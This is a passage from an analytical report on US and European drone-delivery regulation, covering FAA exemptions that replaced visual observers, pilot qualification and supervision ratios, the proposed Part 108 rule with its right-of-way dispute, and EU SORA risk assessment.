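UPS had not asked for relief from the see-and-avoid rule in its exemption petition, having applied for it separately as a waiver. The FAA included it in the exemption anyway to save both sides the paperwork. In place of the pilot's or observer's eyes, it set these conditions:

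- UPS had to declare that its system met the relevant industry standards and supply evidence, including the encounters it had used in testing. The FAA could then evaluate the system and watch it in operation before adding it to the company's operations specifications.
- For each area, UPS had to submit a collision avoidance plan. If it relied on another company's service, the plan had to allow for delays in the data and the command link.
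- It had to publish a notice to other pilots at least 24 hours before flying.
- The drone pilot still had to give way to every crewed aircraft.
- If the radar failed, UPS had to use observers or stop flying.

The exemption alone therefore did not allow UPS to stop using observers. UPS still needed approval for the radar. It planned to begin at The Villages, a retirement community in Florida.

The pilots' union and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, complained that UPS had submitted its test results confidentially. The FAA replied that it had reviewed all the material, including the confidential part. The FAA may therefore have enough information to make a good decision, but nobody else can check the central claim that the radar is as good as an observer. The union also opposed letting companies declare their own compliance. The conditions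 only partly address this concern, because they require evidence but let the FAA decide whether to run its own evaluation.

The agricultural pilots had another reason to worry, because they work at the heights where the drones fly and the general point about empty sky below 400 feet doesn't apply to them. The FAA answered that they could read the daily notices. The notices help pilots who check them, but relying on them also gives those pilots some of the work of avoiding collisions, which is legally supposed to fall to the drone.

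Removing the observers did not immediately save UPS any labour. In the company's example, a route with a pilot at one end and two observers needed three people. Moving the pilot to Kentucky while keeping the observers would have raised that to four, because someone on site had to take over the pilot's work there. With the radar, UPS planned to use three people again, one remote pilot and two ground crew, depending on the route. Apart from watching for aircraft, the ground crew would do everything the observers had done, including inspecting the drone and looking out for crowds, new obstacles and bad weather. UPS saves labour only when the pilot takes on more drones, or when the ground crew can handle more flights because they no longer have to watch for aircraft.

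### One precedent, several kinds of sensor

Other operators soon got permission to fly without observers.

| Operator | Approval | What replaced the observers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPS Flight Forward | September 2023 | Ground radar, once approved | Planned to start at The Villages, Florida |
| Zipline | September 2023 | Microphones and ADS-B on the drone | Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas |
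| Wing | December 2023 | ADS-B | Part of the Dallas area where crewed aircraft must broadcast |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Detect and avoid on the drone | A new model, the MK30, followed in November 2024 |

Zipline asked the FAA to let it use its detect-and-avoid systems "in lieu of using visual observers" (*Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; Zipline, Inc*, 2023). The FAA approved the request, finding Zipline's reasons "similar in all material respects" to those in the earlier UPS case (quoted in McNabb, *FAA Authorizes Zipline for Drone Delivery Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, 2023).

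UPS's radar was on the ground and Zipline's microphones were on the drone, but both companies proposed to remove the observers and rely on a system that the FAA would examine. FreightWaves reports that the agency judged Zipline's system, combined with restrictions on its flights, to be as safe as observers along the route. Reviewing applications this way is efficient, but most of the safety case then rests on the examination of each system, and outsiders see little of that examination.

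Wing (2023) announced that its drones were approved to use ADS-B, without observers, to avoid other aircraft, but only in a major area of Dallas airspace where traditional aircraft must continually broadcast their position.

Six of the ten public comments on Wing's request supported it, according to Revolution.Aero's *Wing granted BVLOS authorisation by FAA*. Supporters included Walmart, which sells through Wing, and two of Wing's competitors, UPS and Manna. The pilots' union and the agricultural pilots again objected that they had too little information. The FAA again cited the UPS decision but altered some conditions to "conform to current policy", so the UPS terms are only a guide to Wing's.

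Amazon had asked for the same change in August 2023 for an earlier drone, the MK27-2 (FAA, *Petition for Exemption*, 2023). *Amazon gets FAA approval to expand Prime Air drone deliveries* (Hadero, 2024) reported the approval the following May. *Amazon Prime Air drones take flight in Phoenix, Ariz* (Robotics 24/7, 2024) reported that the MK30 also had approval to fly beyond sight. Amazon describes a remote pilot who relies on technology to "monitor and control the drone at all times". Removing the observers made the pilot more important, because nobody outdoors was watching the sky as a second check.

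### Fewer qualifications for pilots

The FAA also lowered its requirements for pilots while it was replacing observers with equipment. Part 135 normally requires the pilot in command of even a simple fair-weather flight to have a commercial pilot certificate and 500 hours' experience, including at least 25 on cross-country flights at night. UPS's drone pilots originally held commercial certificates. In April 2021 the FAA let the company use people with only a Part 107 certificate, which requires a written test but no flight test. AIN (2021) suggested that the decision could set an important precedent for an industry that expected difficulty recruiting enough trained people.

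The FAA initially added requirements for UPS pilots without commercial certificates. They had to fly under supervision first, train every six months instead of every twelve, and take extra checks in normal operations, half of them with an FAA inspector. After more than two years, the FAA compared these pilots with UPS's commercially certified ones, found that they performed about equally well, and removed the extra requirements.

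This is a sensible way to relax a rule, because the company had to produce evidence while the safeguards were still in place. The evidence is limited, though, because the FAA published no figures from the comparison and UPS planned to start its remote operation with one drone per pilot. The results are a good reason to think that someone can supervise a single M2 without having learned to fly a plane. They are much weaker evidence about supervising a fleet, where the difficulty may be dividing attention rather than knowing how to fly.

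The FAA treated medical standards similarly. It allowed Amazon's pilots to hold a third-class medical certificate instead of a second-class one, citing the drone's high level of automation, and later did the same for UPS. The main difference is that a second-class certificate requires a medical examination every 12 months, while a third-class one requires it every 60 months, or every 24 for pilots over 40. The pilots' union warned about conditions that could suddenly incapacitate a pilot, and the Transport Workers Union argued against any added risk to a "single point of failure".

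The FAA's position is reasonable for one drone on a fixed route, since the aircraft can usually finish the trip without help. The unions' argument gets stronger as each pilot supervises more drones, because if a pilot responsible for twenty drones collapses, all of them are unsupervised until someone notices. A second person in the room would help, and UPS planned to include a more senior person with a commercial certificate who could oversee and assist several pilots.

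In the FAA's *Petition for Exemption*, Zipline also seeks permission for its pilots to use an ordinary driver's licence instead of a medical certificate, and for its drones to fly in "low to zero visibility".

### Where the supervision ratio is set

The UPS exemption starts at one drone per pilot and sets out a procedure for raising that ratio. The FAA can authorise a higher ratio for the company's operation, but each pilot also has an individual limit, so two pilots at the company could lawfully supervise different numbers of drones. Pilots must train and pass their tests at the highest ratio the company wants for them. The FAA also limits how many launch sites a pilot may cover at once, which matters because drones from different sites may face different weather.

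Before September 2023, UPS had to pass FAA validation testing every time it raised a pilot's ratio. The FAA now decides whether a test is necessary, on the grounds that some increases add little complexity. This is reasonable for a step from 1:2 to 1:3, but several small steps can add up to a large increase, and the exemption sets no threshold above which a test is required. The FAA can at least check how long each pilot works with several drones and how long with the maximum number, because UPS has to record both.

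Any ratio above 1:1 is therefore set in a separate authorisation, not in the published exemption. UPS mentions letters of authorisation for its pilots, which it expected to amend when it changed the number of people working on each flight. The FAA does not routinely publish such documents. Zipline's and Wing's approvals follow the UPS model, so their working ratios are probably in similar documents. The public can read the rules for changing the ratio but may have to rely on the company for the number.

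The pilot's duty stays the same regardless of the number of drones. The UPS exemption requires the pilot in command (PIC) to track every flight and "maintain situational awareness of each aircraft under that PIC's control". A pilot overseeing twenty drones cannot meet this requirement in the same sense as a pilot overseeing one. The FAA could interpret it to mean that the pilot must know the general state of the fleet and respond to alerts, but the exemption contains no such definition and no test of whether a pilot has enough awareness of each drone.

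## What would the proposed United States rule, Part 108, change?

Part 108 would replace the remote pilot in command with a responsible company. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) jointly proposed the rule on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). It is not yet law. The final version has been with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, since 10 July 2026. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December, and the review was still going on the next morning (Ryan, 2026). The version under review may differ from the proposal.

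The drone industry wants the rule because the current system of individual permissions is slow. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade body, argues in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that waivers and exemptions have made new uses possible but kept them small. Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline operator who needs 20 waivers for inspections that a single certificate might cover. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that drones under the proposal would fly at or below 400 feet, from pre-designated sites with controlled access, in FAA-approved areas.

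### A company in place of a pilot

In the proposal's introduction, quoted by Pilot Institute, the FAA writes that as drones become more autonomous "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". It would therefore divide the pilot's job between two people and make the company responsible for both.

The first is the operations supervisor, who would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" how safely and securely the company flies its drones. The wording is very close to the old rule about the pilot in command, but a pilot's authority covers only the aircraft he or she is flying. The operations supervisor would answer for every drone in the fleet, even when off duty, and would not have to watch any flights.

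The flight coordinator would watch the screen, with what the FAA calls "tactical oversight" of drones in the air, and step in when necessary. If a drone starts losing power over a main road, the coordinator has seconds to choose a response and no time to telephone the operations supervisor, who has final authority. The supervisor would therefore have to exercise that authority mostly through decisions made beforehand, such as the wind limits, the number of staff on a shift and the instructions for a failing battery. This suits delivery drones fairly well, since engineers and planners already make most of the important decisions before take-off. It works less well for problems that nobody planned for, so companies would be wise to put in writing what a coordinator may do without asking.

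The FAA would not examine or license either person. A company could choose an operations supervisor based on training, experience or expertise, and the company would decide whether the candidate was qualified. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's summary of the proposal, adds that the supervisor must fully understand the regulations, the company's policies and the particular aircraft's requirements.

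Manufacturers would take on more responsibility too. Each manufacturer would test its design against standards that industry bodies write and the FAA approves, then declare that the design complies. The FAA's acceptance of that declaration, called airworthiness acceptance, would replace traditional certification. Manufacturers would also have to publish each model's operating limits, collect flight data, keep the data for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request.

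The FAA would examine less in advance but receive more information afterwards. Companies would report their total flight data every month, safety events within ten days and security incidents within four days. This trade-off could be worthwhile, because the FAA might see a pattern in regular figures from every operator that it would not see in any single application. That depends on companies reporting honestly and on the FAA having enough staff to read the reports.

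### Five hours and no licence

A new flight coordinator would need five hours' operating experience on the specific make and model, supervised by a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. To stay qualified, the coordinator would then need five hours in every 12 calendar months. The company would run the rest of the training. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes this as a radical shift away from licensing individual pilots. Nilsson's list of training subjects includes the drone's speed, altitude and equipment requirements and the rules for flying over people and in controlled airspace.

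Five hours is enough time for a trainee to learn the screen, but probably not to see a real failure. If a round trip takes six minutes, a trainee would see 50 trips by watching one drone at a time, or 1,000 by watching 20 at once. If, for illustration, one trip in 10,000 needed a person to intervene, a trainee who watched 1,000 trips would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing one that did. Nearly all practice at handling failures would have to come from simulations, so the content of the company's training matters much more than the number of hours.

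The proposal goes further than the FAA's decision to let UPS use pilots with only a Part 107 certificate, because it would allow people with no certificate. The agency's comparison of Part 107 pilots with commercially certified ones is little evidence about people who have neither certificate.

The FAA would not license flight coordinators under Part 108, although it licenses airline dispatchers, who do similar work. Like a coordinator, a dispatcher works at a desk on the ground, follows several flights at once, watches the weather and never touches the controls. Dispatchers at scheduled US airlines must pass FAA written and practical tests and hold a certificate, and they share responsibility with the captain for planning, delaying and releasing flights. The FAA requires this certificate even though an airliner also has two licensed pilots in the cockpit, while the drones that coordinators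 oversee have no pilot. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed dispatcher, asks the FAA to "raise the accountability bar" for anyone who makes operational decisions.

An airliner carries hundreds of people and a delivery drone carries only a small package, which is a sound reason to require less of drone coordinators than of airline dispatchers. The FAA can also fairly say that it would hold the company to account, and a company that might lose permission to fly has a strong reason to train its staff. However, a licence, besides proving competence, belongs to the individual, who can lose it for going along with an unsafe order and can take it to another employer after refusing one. A coordinator whose only qualification comes from the company is in a weaker position to tell that company to stop flying on a busy Friday evening. A short FAA test, closer to the Part 107 examination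 than to the dispatcher's, would meet much of this objection with little burden.

The government would still vet flight coordinators for security risks, but would leave it to employers to check whether they could do the job. According to Pilot Institute, operations supervisors and flight coordinators would undergo a TSA threat assessment, and all operations staff would need a background check.

Part 108 would barely change the limits on working hours for delivery companies. Staff could still work up to 14 hours a day and 50 a week, with the same rest periods as at UPS. These limits still don't cover how long someone may watch a screen between breaks.

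### Must there always be a coordinator?

Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every flight needs a flight coordinator or only those where the manufacturer's instructions call for one. Pilot Institute lists the coordinator among the roles an operator must fill. Nilsson calls the operations supervisor "required", but her description of coordinators covers only who may direct flights and how many aircraft each person may handle.

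Other details fit either reading. Manufacturers' manuals would have to state the ratio of drones to coordinators, which suggests that the FAA expects flights normally to have a coordinator. But a manufacturer that can set the ratio might also specify that a particular model needs no coordinator. A hobbyist's permit would not require an operations supervisor or five hours of experience, but it would still limit the drone to 10 nautical miles from its flight coordinator. So the FAA expected even the simplest flights to have a coordinator, though perhaps because a hobbyist's drone is less automated than Zipline's.

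It remains unsettled whether every flight needs a coordinator or whether the manufacturer's instructions decide. If every flight needs one, companies could assign more drones to each coordinator but could not eliminate the role. If the manufacturer's instructions decide, a company could lawfully fly drones that nobody was watching once the FAA had accepted a design whose manual allowed it, though the operations supervisor would still be responsible for those flights. The decision to remove human oversight would then be made during the approval of an aircraft design, where few people outside the industry would look for it. Any company planning unattended flights should rely on the wording of section 108.310 in the final rule, not on a summary.

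### As many drones as one person can safely manage

Proposed section 108.210(b) would forbid a company from assigning a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage, but it sets no maximum number. According to Nilsson's summary, the coordinator must be able to manage them safely in emergencies as well as in normal flight.

The mention of emergencies could greatly change how many drones one coordinator can manage. Suppose a coordinator needs thirty seconds to handle each drone in trouble. If one drone out of twenty develops a fault, the coordinator is busy for half a minute while the other nineteen carry on. If jamming disrupts satellite navigation for all twenty and each needs a separate decision, the work takes ten minutes, which is longer than a six-minute round trip. If no drone could safely wait more than three minutes, the coordinator could manage only six. A single command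 that safely landed or recalled the whole fleet would require only one decision, so the limit would rise again.

The legal maximum would therefore depend on which emergencies a company had to plan for and on what its software could do in them. Nilsson writes that FAA-approved standards would be used to judge what someone can safely handle. In practice, those standards and the ratio in the manufacturer's manual would probably matter more than section 108.210(b).

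This differs from current practice, in which the FAA starts from one drone per pilot and authorises each increase. A good argument for leaving a number out of the rule is that changing a federal regulation takes years, and a figure that suited today's drones would soon be too low for some models and might already be too high for others. The evidence on safe ratios also would not support one figure for every system.

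However, whether a coordinator can "safely manage" a given number of drones is much easier to judge after an accident than before one. The operating company would normally make the first judgement, and it saves money with every drone it assigns to a coordinator. The manufacturer's ratio is a useful check if a different company builds the drones. But Wing, Zipline and Amazon design their own aircraft, so each would write the manual it has to follow. For them, the FAA's review of the design would be the main outside check on the ratio.

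### No joysticks

The proposal would also stop people from flying these drones by hand. Under what the FAA calls simplified user interaction, the person picks from a limited set of commands and software does all the steering. A coordinator could order a drone to hold, divert or land, but could not take over with a stick and throttle.

The FAA's proposal would require the drone's design to keep it stable without human help, even in abnormal conditions, including bad weather and equipment failure. This is the FAA's answer to the objection that manual control is the last resort when automation fails. Airline pilots, for example, disconnect a malfunctioning autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves.

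For delivery drones, the FAA's argument is stronger. Wing's pilots already work without joysticks, and without a camera view they would have only a dot on a map to steer by. With a delay of half a second in each direction, a Wing drone cruising at 104 km/h travels 29 metres between sending its position and receiving a correction. A pilot trying to steady a wobbling drone under those conditions could easily make the wobble worse, especially if they hadn't flown by hand for months.

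The ban would hinder other operators more. An inspector watching a cracked bridge bearing on a live camera may well want to move the drone slightly sideways by hand, and can see the obstacle to avoid because it is the bearing itself.

The ban on manual control also helps explain why the FAA asks little of coordinators, since people who can't fly the aircraft have little need for flying skill. But together, the ban and the modest requirements make operations depend heavily on the automation. If a fault occurs that the designers didn't foresee, the coordinator has neither the training nor the controls to improvise and can only choose the least bad of the available commands.

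### Permits and certificates

Companies would need one of two approvals, depending on the size of the operation and how many people live beneath it. A permit would cover smaller, less risky services, while a certificate would cover larger ones and bring closer FAA scrutiny. Pilot Institute gives these terms for parcel delivery.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Up to 100 | No general limit |
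| Maximum weight | 55 pounds | 110 pounds |
| Population density | Up to Category 3 of 5 | Higher categories too, with added conditions |
| Safety organisation | Operations manual | Also a safety management system, a training programme and assessments of communications and ground risk |
| Dangerous goods | Barred, with narrow exceptions | Separate requirements |

The limit of 100 drones applies to the company, not to each coordinator. It would not prevent one person from supervising all 100 if the company could show that he or she could manage them safely.

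Delivery companies would probably reach the permit's population limit before its limit of 100 drones. With 100 drones kept in the air on six-minute trips, a permit holder could make 1,000 deliveries an hour, enough for a small town. But Category 4 begins within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people, and Category 5 within half a mile of 2,500 or more. Many American suburbs must meet at least the Category 4 threshold, so companies would often need a certificate to serve ordinary suburbs, however few drones they had.

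A safety management system is an organisation's formal process for finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. The proposed rule would require one only of certificate holders, which is sensible in principle because a service with six drones has less to manage. However, the formal check on whether coordinators are coping would then be strongest in the largest companies, which are the most likely to have such a system already.

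Operators in Category 3 and above would have to use an approved method of strategic deconfliction. Under a companion rule, Part 146, the FAA would certify the firms that provide strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring services. In Category 5, drones would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

The FAA would sort places into categories using LandScan USA, a set of population estimates from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These estimates can describe a neighbourhood but not a temporary crowd, such as the one at a school football match. The proposal would separately ban flights over open-air assemblies, but it does not specifically define them and leaves the FAA to decide case by case, as the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reports in *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. Someone at the company would still have to know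 about the match, because a coordinator who has only a map of drones and nearby aircraft would not see the crowd.

### Who has to give way

The fiercest dispute is about right of way. Drones currently have to give way to every crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, they would still give way to any aircraft that broadcast its position, either by ADS-B or by an approved "electronic conspicuity" device, a simpler transmitter that does a similar job. They would also give way to all aircraft, broadcasting or not, in these places:

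- on the way into or out of an airport or heliport
- in Class B or Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports
- over Category 5 areas, the most densely populated

Outside the protected places, an aircraft that was not broadcasting its position would have to give way to a delivery drone. This would apply even to aircraft that are legally flying without a signal, such as one whose transmitter has failed or a police helicopter that the government has authorised to keep its position private.

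Crewed aviation groups objected at once. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many of the provisions would "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. Pilot Institute reports that labour groups and AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, have also opposed the change.

Part of the disagreement is about how many aircraft fly at low altitude. In its comments, AOPA (2025) accuses the FAA of relying on a flawed "big sky" theory, in which so few aircraft fly low that collisions are unlikely. Vertical Aviation International (VAI), which represents the helicopter industry, reports in *Part 108* that a small sample of its utility operators flew more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures, including more than 25,000 hours within 50 feet.

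The second number matters because the FAA would relax the rules on detecting other aircraft within 50 feet of structures such as power lines and bridges, on the assumption that crewed aircraft rarely go there. VAI says that drones in these "shielded" areas would also have right of way. Its figures show that the FAA cannot treat the space beside a power line as empty, though they don't show how often a helicopter would meet a drone. The proposal would partly address this risk by requiring the drone operator to get permission from the structure's owner, since a power company presumably knows when it has sent a helicopter to inspect its lines.

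The proposal would also give the duty to avoid a collision to the person least able to carry it out. Right of way only helps if the pilot who must give way can see the other aircraft. In the earlier example, the helicopter and the drone approach each other at 93 metres a second. If the helicopter's pilot first noticed the drone at 400 metres, which might be optimistic for an object that weighs 5 kg, a little over four seconds would remain. Even an alert supervisor needs about ten seconds to notice a warning and act on it. The helicopter pilot could not count on a display to show the drone either, because the FAA currently forbids Wing's drones, for example, from broadcasting ADS-B.

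The coordinator could seldom help either. On a screen like Wing's, a silent helicopter doesn't appear at all.

AOPA would keep the existing principle that the less manoeuvrable aircraft has priority. It would also require every drone flying beyond sight to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. A joint paper on AOPA's website (2025) finds the FAA's proposal inconsistent because it would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft in Class B and C airspace but not in most other places. The requirement would therefore be strictest around busy airports, where such aircraft are rarest. In the FAA's defence, a collision there could be far worse, and more people live underneath.

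The industry group AUVSI responds that the requirements should match the risk of each operation. Extra sensors add cost, and Matternet's M2 would have to be redesigned to fit them. Fitting a small transmitter to a plane may well be cheaper than fitting cameras to every drone, and it would also make the plane visible to other aircraft. According to the joint paper, however, the FAA relies on electronic conspicuity without adequately defining what the devices must do. That makes it hard to ask pilots to buy them.

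The FAA already accepts Zipline's microphones and Amazon's cameras in place of observers, which weakens the argument that detecting silent aircraft is impractical. AOPA's demand would therefore be hardest to meet for companies that rely on ADS-B alone. On the evidence available, AOPA has the stronger case, at least in rural areas, where silent aircraft are most common and the FAA would require the least of drones.

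In January 2026 the FAA responded to the criticism by reopening public comments on only right of way and electronic conspicuity, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations; Reopening of Comment Period*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, then found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft (report GAO-26-107648), according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. That finding supports the critics' view that the FAA has unfinished work here, but it does not show that AOPA's solution is right.

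### From exemptions to the new rule

The FAA has missed both deadlines Congress set in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. It had four months to propose a rule and another 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The proposal came nearly 11 months late. The first round of comments closed on 6 October 2025, and the proposal's Federal Register entry lists 1,025,014 of them. That number is so large that it may be an error or include every signature on mass mailings.

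On the day of the missed deadline, AUVSI called on the administration to publish Parts 108 and 146, saying that operators had built their plans around the timetable. AOPA, by contrast, has asked for a supplemental proposal that deals with right of way and its other concerns before the FAA finishes the rule. That would add another round of comments and delay the rule further.

After the final rule is published, each drone model would still need airworthiness acceptance before a company could fly it under Part 108, and the company would have to apply for a permit at least 120 days in advance. The TSA also plans its own final rule on security. In Aviation Week's *Waypoint*, industry officials describe Part 108 as a starting point, which seems about right for a delivery company.

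Nilsson explains that existing waivers and exemptions would remain valid for a transition period set by the FAA, after which holders would have to comply with Part 108. Flights within sight could continue under Part 107, but the FAA would stop granting waivers under it for flights beyond sight. The length of the transition matters to companies with thousands of customers, because a company whose exemption expired before its new approval arrived would have to stop flying. AUVSI has singled out the transition as a part of the rule that the FAA needs to get right.

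## What do international rules and other countries require?

Most drone law outside the United States also treats having a remote pilot as the default, but countries differ on whether to limit how many drones that pilot may supervise. The European Union already has a legal route for flights in which no pilot can intervene. Operators there must show that a flight is safe enough, however many people supervise it.

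### International standards mostly cover larger aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common standards for national aviation regulators, has new rules for remotely piloted aircraft. They hardly affect parcel delivery, because a drone delivering within a suburb crosses no border and uses no airport. Part IV of ICAO's *Annex 6* covers international flights by aircraft that meet ICAO's airworthiness standards. It was due to apply from 26 November 2026 and sets out how a company obtains an operator certificate, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* says the rules support flights in controlled airspace and at controlled aerodromes. They suit a large cargo drone flying between airports in two countries.

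ICAO has also been slow to deal with one pilot controlling several aircraft. Its 2015 manual on remotely piloted aircraft excluded both that arrangement and autonomous aircraft. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind ICAO, requires special authorisation from a country before an aircraft flies over its territory without a pilot. For deliveries within one country, national regulators decide how many people must watch the drones.

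### What European law means by "autonomous"

Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories by risk. Simple flights within the pilot's sight are "open" and need no prior permission, while the riskiest are "certified" and regulated much like crewed aviation. Delivery flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into the "specific" category, in which the operator needs an authorisation from the national regulator.

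The EU regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (EUR-Lex, 2025). The drone's own abilities don't affect this classification, so a drone that plans its route, avoids a helicopter and lowers a parcel by itself is not autonomous in this sense if someone can order it to land. Zipline's "fully autonomous" flights would not count either if a supervisor could stop them.

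Losing the command link does not change a flight's legal category either, at least in the United Kingdom, which uses the same definition. *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), explains that a drone returning home automatically after losing its link is following a pre-programmed emergency procedure, which is not an autonomous operation.

In its explanation for the public, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone follows a route that the operator sets beforehand, so a pilot must be able to take over when something happens that it wasn't programmed for. This distinction makes sense in engineering but doesn't match the legal one. A crude drone with no radio link would be autonomous in law but not under EASA's description,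 and a very capable drone with a "land now" button would be autonomous only under EASA's description.

The legal definition also leaves a gap when the link and controls work but nobody is at the desk. The flight may not be autonomous, because intervention is technically possible. Yet EU law describes a remote pilot as someone who, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to change it at any time, and nobody is doing that here. On a cautious reading, an operator must either provide a pilot who is actually monitoring the flight or get approval for an autonomous operation.

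### The pilot's duties, with or without a pilot

In the specific category, the remote pilot must be fit for duty and have the competence the authorisation requires. Before a flight, the pilot must check the airspace restrictions, the surroundings and the condition of the drone. During the flight, the pilot must keep within the authorisation, avoid crewed aircraft, and stop the flight if continuing would endanger people, animals, property or other aircraft.

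The regulation normally requires the operator to name a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, the operator must instead make sure that the duties a remote pilot would have are properly allocated throughout the flight. For instance, software might handle collision avoidance, while a dispatcher checks the airspace restrictions before take-off.

EU law therefore permits unattended delivery flights in principle. EASA confirms that the rules bar autonomous drones only from the open category and allow them in the specific category, where the regulator can check each system more closely. But the operator has to persuade a regulator that something other than a pilot will perform every one of the pilot's duties. Operators can fairly easily assign avoiding other aircraft to software, but it is much harder to show that software will recognise every situation in which a flight should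 stop.

### A worked example: a delivery drone over a suburb

Operators in the specific category usually justify their operations with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). A group of national regulators, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, developed SORA, and EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. The full method is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

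SORA's two main targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours. To meet them, the operator has to keep the flight under control. SORA defines loss of control partly as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence".

The operator scores the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting crewed aircraft, then combines the scores into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must meet stricter requirements and provide stronger proof.

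One example is a drone 1.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres a second, which is close to Wing's cruising speed. It flies below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace, over a suburb with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre.

| Step | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | Size, speed and population density | 6 |
| Credit for shelter | Most people are indoors, and the drone would not penetrate a house | 6 − 1 = 5 |
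| Credit for a parachute | It softens the impact, and the operator has good evidence that it works | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Air risk | Low-level uncontrolled airspace over a built-up area | Class c, on a scale from a to d |
| SAIL | Ground risk 4 combined with air risk c | IV |

In this example, the parachute alone does not lower the SAIL, because in air risk class c the SAIL is IV for every ground risk score up to 5. If the operator can show that few crewed aircraft use this airspace, the air risk may fall to class b, which would lower the SAIL to III. That reduction also depends on the parachute, because without it the ground risk score would be 5 and the SAIL would stay at IV even in class b.

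Moving from SAIL IV to SAIL III matters commercially because EASA has to verify the drone's design at SAIL IV, whereas at SAIL III the national regulator may accept the designer's statement that the drone complies.

The result also depends on avoiding crowds. Over an open-air crowd with more than 50,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone would start with a ground risk score of 8, and its operator could not claim credit for shelter. The parachute would lower the score to 7, which means SAIL VI. Someone therefore has to know where crowds will gather, as under the proposed Part 108.

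### Where supervision enters the assessment

This calculation does not include the number of drones per supervisor, so a service with one pilot per drone and a service with one pilot per 40 drones would both get SAIL IV. Supervision comes in afterwards, when the operator must meet 17 safety objectives. Four of them mainly concern the people in charge of the flight.

| Objective | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL VI |
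|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew has up-to-date training | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Crew members coordinate properly | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| The crew is fit for duty | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| The screens and controls suit the people using them | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These grades combine how much a measure reduces risk with how well the operator or designer can prove it. A low grade usually requires only a declaration, a medium grade generally requires supporting evidence, and a high grade requires the regulator or a body it appoints to check the claim.

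In the suburban example, training and fitness would need a medium grade at either SAIL III or SAIL IV. The operator would have to set and log duty and rest times, but only a high grade requires the crew to meet medical standards that the regulator verifies. European delivery supervisors may therefore work under lighter medical requirements than UPS's pilots, who need at least a third-class medical certificate. EASA also says operators may consider "regular breaks", a suggestion that goes further than the FAA's conditions for UPS.

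The objective for screens and controls has a more serious weakness, because EASA expects two important checks only at the high grade, which applies at SAIL VI. One checks that the crew's workload stays acceptable in normal flight and in emergencies, and the other checks whether the system ranks alarms by urgency. At every grade from low upwards, the screens and controls must not confuse the crew, cause unreasonable fatigue or contribute to dangerous errors. Both checks are very important for a supervisor watching 20 drones over a suburb at SAIL III or IV, because the main danger is that several drones will need attention at once.

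A national regulator can still ask for a workload study at a lower level, and a careful one probably would. SORA also covers fleets in general terms. EASA defines "multiple simultaneous operations" as flights by several drones under common management and expects the operator to keep its own drones apart. But SORA leaves the risk of two drones colliding to future versions and gives no method for calculating how many drones one pilot can safely supervise.

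### What flight hours can prove

Operators can replace some of the paperwork with test results. Up to SAIL III, a designer can support certain safety claims by testing the drone for a set number of hours without it going out of control: 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III.

These numbers assume that losses of control happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So after 3,000 hours without a loss of control, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. With six-minute round trips, that is one in 10,000 trips.

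EASA lets an operator use the same approach to expand. For example, a company approved for areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre could seek approval for areas with up to 5,000 after flying 3,000 hours without losing control of a drone. The conditions must otherwise stay the same, and the company must show that the more densely populated area brings no new hazards or that it has dealt with them.

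A record of 3,000 flight hours is good evidence about the aircraft but much weaker evidence about their supervisors. A fleet with 20 drones in the air at a time completes those hours in 150 hours of operation, which is less than four 40-hour weeks for one person. By then the drones may have flown 30,000 trips, but the supervisor could easily never have dealt with two faults at once. EASA still accepts 3,000 hours as one way to support the claim that the screens and controls are suitable at SAIL III.

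The test flights must also follow the procedures and crew training in the operator's authorisation. If the supervision ratio is part of those procedures, as it should be, hours flown with one person supervising five drones can't on their own justify having one person supervise 20, which is harder.

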